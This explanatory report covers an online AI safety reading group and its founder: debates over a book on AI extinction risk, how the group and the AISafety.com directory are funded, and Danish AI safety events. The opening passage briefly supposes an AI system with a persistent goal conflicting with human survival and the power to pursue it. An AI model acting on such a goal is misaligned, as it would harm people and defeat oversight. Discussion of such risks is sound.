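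A commenter under the post defended the conclusion without mentioning evolution. When developers optimise a very complicated system for a good score, they can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so they can't be confident about what it will do in unfamiliar situations unless they study it further. This argument is harder to dispute than the analogy, but it proves less. It gives developers a reason to be uncertain about a system's goals, and to look inside it or test it more widely. To argue that the system would cause human extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that it would have a persistent goal that conflicts with human survival, and enough power to pursue it.

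Elverlin and Kašpárek still disagreed about the conclusion after preparing their presentation. Both also attended a separate online book club on the book, listed for 21 November 2025 in the club's schedule, *AI zeitgeist*. According to the club's unsigned *Discussion notes*, Kašpárek now saw more problems with the authors' arguments and was thinking about alignment less. Elverlin had become slightly more pessimistic, because the book's hostile reception among effective altruists had convinced him that communicating about AI safety was extremely difficult.

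### Close reading and a host with a declared view

Elverlin described his approach as "critical text analysis" in *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*. He was responding to a 158-minute interview from July 2020 in which Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher, questioned the traditional case for AI risk. Elverlin answered with 80 minutes of video from sessions 196 and 197. He complained that people rarely place their qualifications carefully when they speak, and that Garfinkel didn't say exactly where the arguments he was criticising came from. His main finding was that several of those arguments don't appear in *Superintelligence* or the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

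This kind of reading is good at catching a critic who attacks something the author never wrote, but it can't show that the author is right. It also depends on choosing the right text. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, pointed out that Garfinkel had put some of the arguments in writing. Elverlin had seen those documents but dismissed them early on, and he admitted that this might have been a mistake. Lempel said he probably wouldn't have time to watch the videos. An author can skim a written reply in a few minutes and quote the sentence that is wrong, but has to sit through a recording to find it. This may be one reason the recorded replies have led to so little visible discussion.

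Elverlin wrote in comments on the EA Forum that delaying AI by five years would reduce existential risk by about 10 percentage points. He gave a 5% chance that nothing dramatic would happen before 2031, and was 80% certain that he would greatly reduce his involvement in AI safety in that case. At the book club he said that both the presentation and the proposed solutions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were the best available. He called the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion of making superintelligences very averse to risk "incredibly stupid", and said that people had rejected the idea 20 years earlier.

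Viewers can take these opinions into account when they watch his summaries. Neither Fodor nor Panickssery is known to have attended the session on their work. Drexler and Kašpárek could correct Elverlin while he was speaking. Drexler corrected him almost at once, but the question about tools and agents still got lost.

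## Who has paid for it, and what has it done for the AI safety community?

There is no known grant to the reading group itself, although the records of its most likely funder have large gaps. The known grants went to the AISafety.com website and to a nonprofit that works on it. Elverlin also paid for the site himself for a time.

### A likely funder, but no known grant

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds, gave mostly small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023, including several for projects that resemble the reading group. Neil Crawford received $10,000 to hold gatherings about AI safety for a year, Jérémy Perret received $24,800 for events and other outreach in France, and Wyatt Tessari received $87,000 to connect and expand the AI safety community in Canada.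 Elverlin could plausibly have applied for a similar grant.

Neither he nor the group appears on that list or among the 27 recipients in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Two of the group's former guests did receive money in the later period. Stuart Armstrong got $33,762 to set up a research company, and Vanessa Kosoy got $100,000 for two years of research.

The fund could still have supported the group. A grant from the group's first years would predate both lists, and some recipients stayed anonymous. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) explains that the fund had begun to let recipients opt out of public reports. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 recipients with grants worth $1.41 million did so. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that another 13 opted out in the next eleven months and 25 asked for anonymity. One anonymous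 grant from February 2022 was $32,568 for "AI safety field-building", which could describe almost any project of this kind. Elverlin usually puts his name to his work, so an anonymous grant would be a little surprising, but this is only a guess.

The LTFF no longer takes applications. EA Funds' undated notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, directs people to its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. AISafety.com's directory of funders, *Funding*, still listed the LTFF as open in spring 2026, so the fund probably closed after that, unless the entry was out of date.

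The reading group may never have needed much money, since it runs on shared online platforms and probably depends mostly on Elverlin's time. An LTFF grant for Daniel Filan's podcast *AXRP* gives a rough idea of what that time is worth. Filan received $23,544 for 12 episodes, or just under $2,000 each, to cover his own work and hosting, editing and transcription. At that rate, 36 reading group sessions a year would cost about $70,000. A summary for the group presumably takes less work than a transcribed interview, but if Elverlin has in fact worked unpaid, even a quarter of that sum would be a large contribution from one person.

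### Who pays for AISafety.com

When AISafety.com became a directory in 2024, Elverlin owned the project and paid for it himself. Volunteers did much of the work. The team didn't accept donations, and asked people who liked the site to report problems, suggest changes or volunteer.

The site may also have benefited indirectly from an LTFF grant. Zhang and colleagues report a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit that builds and maintains websites and other shared resources for people in AI safety. About $66,000 was for stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers, and the rest was for software, web domains and other expenses. Bryce Robertson was working full time on AED's projects as a volunteer and wanted a paid role. He also checked the new AISafety.com and worked on its lists of resources, so the LTFF may have been paying for some of his work on the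 site while Elverlin covered the site's bills. Zhang and colleagues don't mention Elverlin or the reading group.

The fund manager who led the investigation strongly supported this grant, but two others who looked at it closely doubted that it was good enough. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, wasn't especially keen on any single AED project. He supported the grant mainly because he had heard of many people whom AED had helped, and because he thought good infrastructure work often helps people in ways that are hard to trace. Other managers worried that AED had taken on too many projects, about 15 at the time, and that newcomers who first encountered AI safety through its websites might come away unimpressed with the whole field. The managers voted to approve the grant. Their general policy was to favour a project that one manager was very excited about if the others were fairly neutral,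 since they expected a few great successes to matter more than many grants that no one objected to.

Since then the main source of money has been the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. In 2025 it recommended $91,000 for AED from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 it recommended $150,000 for AISafety.com, with $29,000 from Tallinn and $121,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The 2026 grant's stated purpose is "General support of AED", which confirms that AED and the website are closely connected. AISafety Info, a separate question-and-answer site, receives its own SFF grants.

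In an undated draft of *About us*, the AISafety.com team put its SFF funding at about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary, and costs such as hosting. The team lists Elverlin as project lead but doesn't say which two people it pays. It mentions the reading group only in his biography, and nothing in its budget description suggests that the money pays for the group's meetings.

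Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder that Elverlin has criticised. In a LessWrong comment, Elverlin complained that a list of what it wanted to fund left out anything "that could really have an impact", and gave MIRI, PauseAI, Lightcone and ControlAI as examples. In SFF's 2026 round, Moskovitz was listed as the source of $3,011,000 for Lightcone and $480,000 for PauseAI Global, as well as most of the money for AISafety.com.

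### What the group offers directly

The group's most direct contribution is a regular meeting that people can join from home. Much of the field's training happens in a few cities. In 2022, for example, the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired promising researchers with mentors in a shared office in Berkeley. The reading group can't offer a mentor or a stipend, but a beginner in a small Danish town can join its evening meetings online.

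The recorded summaries are also the group's own work. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, gave two reasons for funding Filan's podcast that also help in judging the summaries. Hearing researchers talk had sometimes helped her understand their work better than reading their papers, and she thought informal conversation could show why people had done the research and how confident they were in it. The first reason applies fairly well to a half-hour talk with slides, although Elverlin is usually explaining somebody else's work. The second applies mainly to sessions that the author attends.

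Elverlin has also used the meetings to tell people about other events. Around 2017, for example, he promised in a comment from his older LessWrong account, SoerenE, to promote someone else's online discussion to the reading group the next evening.

### From a reading list to a directory

AISafety.com carried the group's reading list before the site's 2024 relaunch. By then volunteers had built several separate lists for people interested in AI safety. The EA Forum post *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* introduced a map of organisations and recommended other sites that listed training programmes, videos and communities. A newcomer had to know about each of these sites. The new AISafety.com collected courses, communities, projects, jobs, events, funders and organisations in one place, and added a reading guide for beginners. A volunteer known as plex, who had helped to start the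 map and ran the training list, also worked on the relaunch.

The team asked readers to be "brutally honest" about how likely they were to use the site within a year. One person who already knew many of the resources said they weren't very likely to use it, but gave a 90% chance of sending it to somebody else. One comment is little evidence of how many people use the site, but it suggests that people who know the field might pass it on to people who don't.

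The current front page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, lets visitors look for an event, explore a map of the field or join a community. Robertson announced the current map in *Map of AI Safety v2* in April 2025. It sorts organisations, programmes and projects into 16 categories. More than 30 volunteers have helped with the site.

The reading group is now one of many entries on AISafety.com. Someone could find a course or a job there without ever hearing of the group, and AED and its volunteers seem to have done most of the work on the directory. Elverlin still played an important part, because he provided the domain, paid for the relaunch and leads the project. But the directory's success isn't evidence that the group's weekly or fortnightly discussions had much effect.

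### Maps, meetups and conferences

In 2017, long before the map now on AISafety.com, Elverlin drew his own *Map of the AI Safety Community*. It shows the community as an imaginary country, modelled on a similar map of the rationalist community by the blogger Scott Alexander. Towns represent people and organisations. Their size reflects how much Elverlin thought they contributed to AI safety, and their position reflects what they work on. He asked for corrections and soon produced version 1.1, in which he moved some organisations, added a series of novels and corrected the spelling of the writer Vernor Vinge's name. One LessWrong reader downvoted the post because the site's guidelines discouraged discussion of the community itself.

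The map shows that Elverlin was trying to help newcomers find their way around the field within about a year of starting the group. He posted it on AISafety.com but didn't present it as the group's work. The later map seems to have a separate origin. Plex started it, and the organisation Nonlinear offered a bounty for it.

Elverlin's events in Denmark are also linked to the reading group mainly through him. Since 2021 he has announced Copenhagen meetups for readers of *Astral Codex Ten*, Alexander's blog. The meetup group organised a conference on existential risk from AI in Brøndby, just outside Copenhagen, on 25 October 2025, with Elverlin as the contact. The announcement, *Copenhagen ACX-Risk from AI*, lists a half-hour presentation of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It doesn't name the speaker, but Elverlin may well have reused his material from the reading group, which was discussing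 the same book that autumn.

The meetup group planned a second conference for 28 February 2026 and announced another the next day. The larger Danish AI Safety Conference was due to follow on a Saturday in late August. Its organisers called it Denmark's first national conference on catastrophic and existential risks from AI, and said it built on three smaller gatherings, probably the meetup group's conferences. The programme included talks on technical research and policy. Rasmus Herlo of the University of Copenhagen was to give the keynote, and Lukas Galke Poech of the University of Southern Denmark was to speak about mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally.

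The Danish AI Safety Conference was free and had 60 places. By June, more than two months before the event, 17 people had signed up on its registration page. The reading group doesn't appear in the announcement. Some of its Danish members may have gone on to help with these events, but no source establishes this. Elverlin had been running the group for almost ten years before anyone announced a national conference, which shows how little else there was in Denmark for people interested in AI safety.

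### Does a long run show an effect?

A sceptic could say that 328 sessions show only that Elverlin is persistent. He chooses to keep going, prepares the talks and doesn't seem to depend on a funder who might ask for results. A grant at least requires someone else to judge a project worthwhile, although the split vote on AED shows that such decisions can be close.

The group reached people who took it seriously, since Kašpárek, the guests and the attendee who wrote up Drexler's answers all put some effort into it. It is much harder to tell whether the group changed what they did, because someone keen enough to spend an evening on an AI safety paper might have read it anyway, though they would have needed other people to discuss it.

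Attendance and view counts would help to measure the group's reach, but they wouldn't be enough to show what it has done for the AI safety community. Participants could provide better evidence by describing what they did differently because of the group, such as changing jobs, starting a research project or giving up a mistaken argument. But people who remember the group fondly would be more likely to answer than those who came once and left.

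Professional funders have had similar trouble judging this kind of work. Zhang and colleagues could point to 100,000 to 200,000 views for a typical video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube. They found his other work, which included advising researchers on how to communicate their results, much harder to assess because much of the evidence was private or difficult to collect. Bergal had survey data on how people rated Filan's podcast, but she didn't look at it closely because she already expected to fund him. She relied mostly on the several episodes she had listened to or read.
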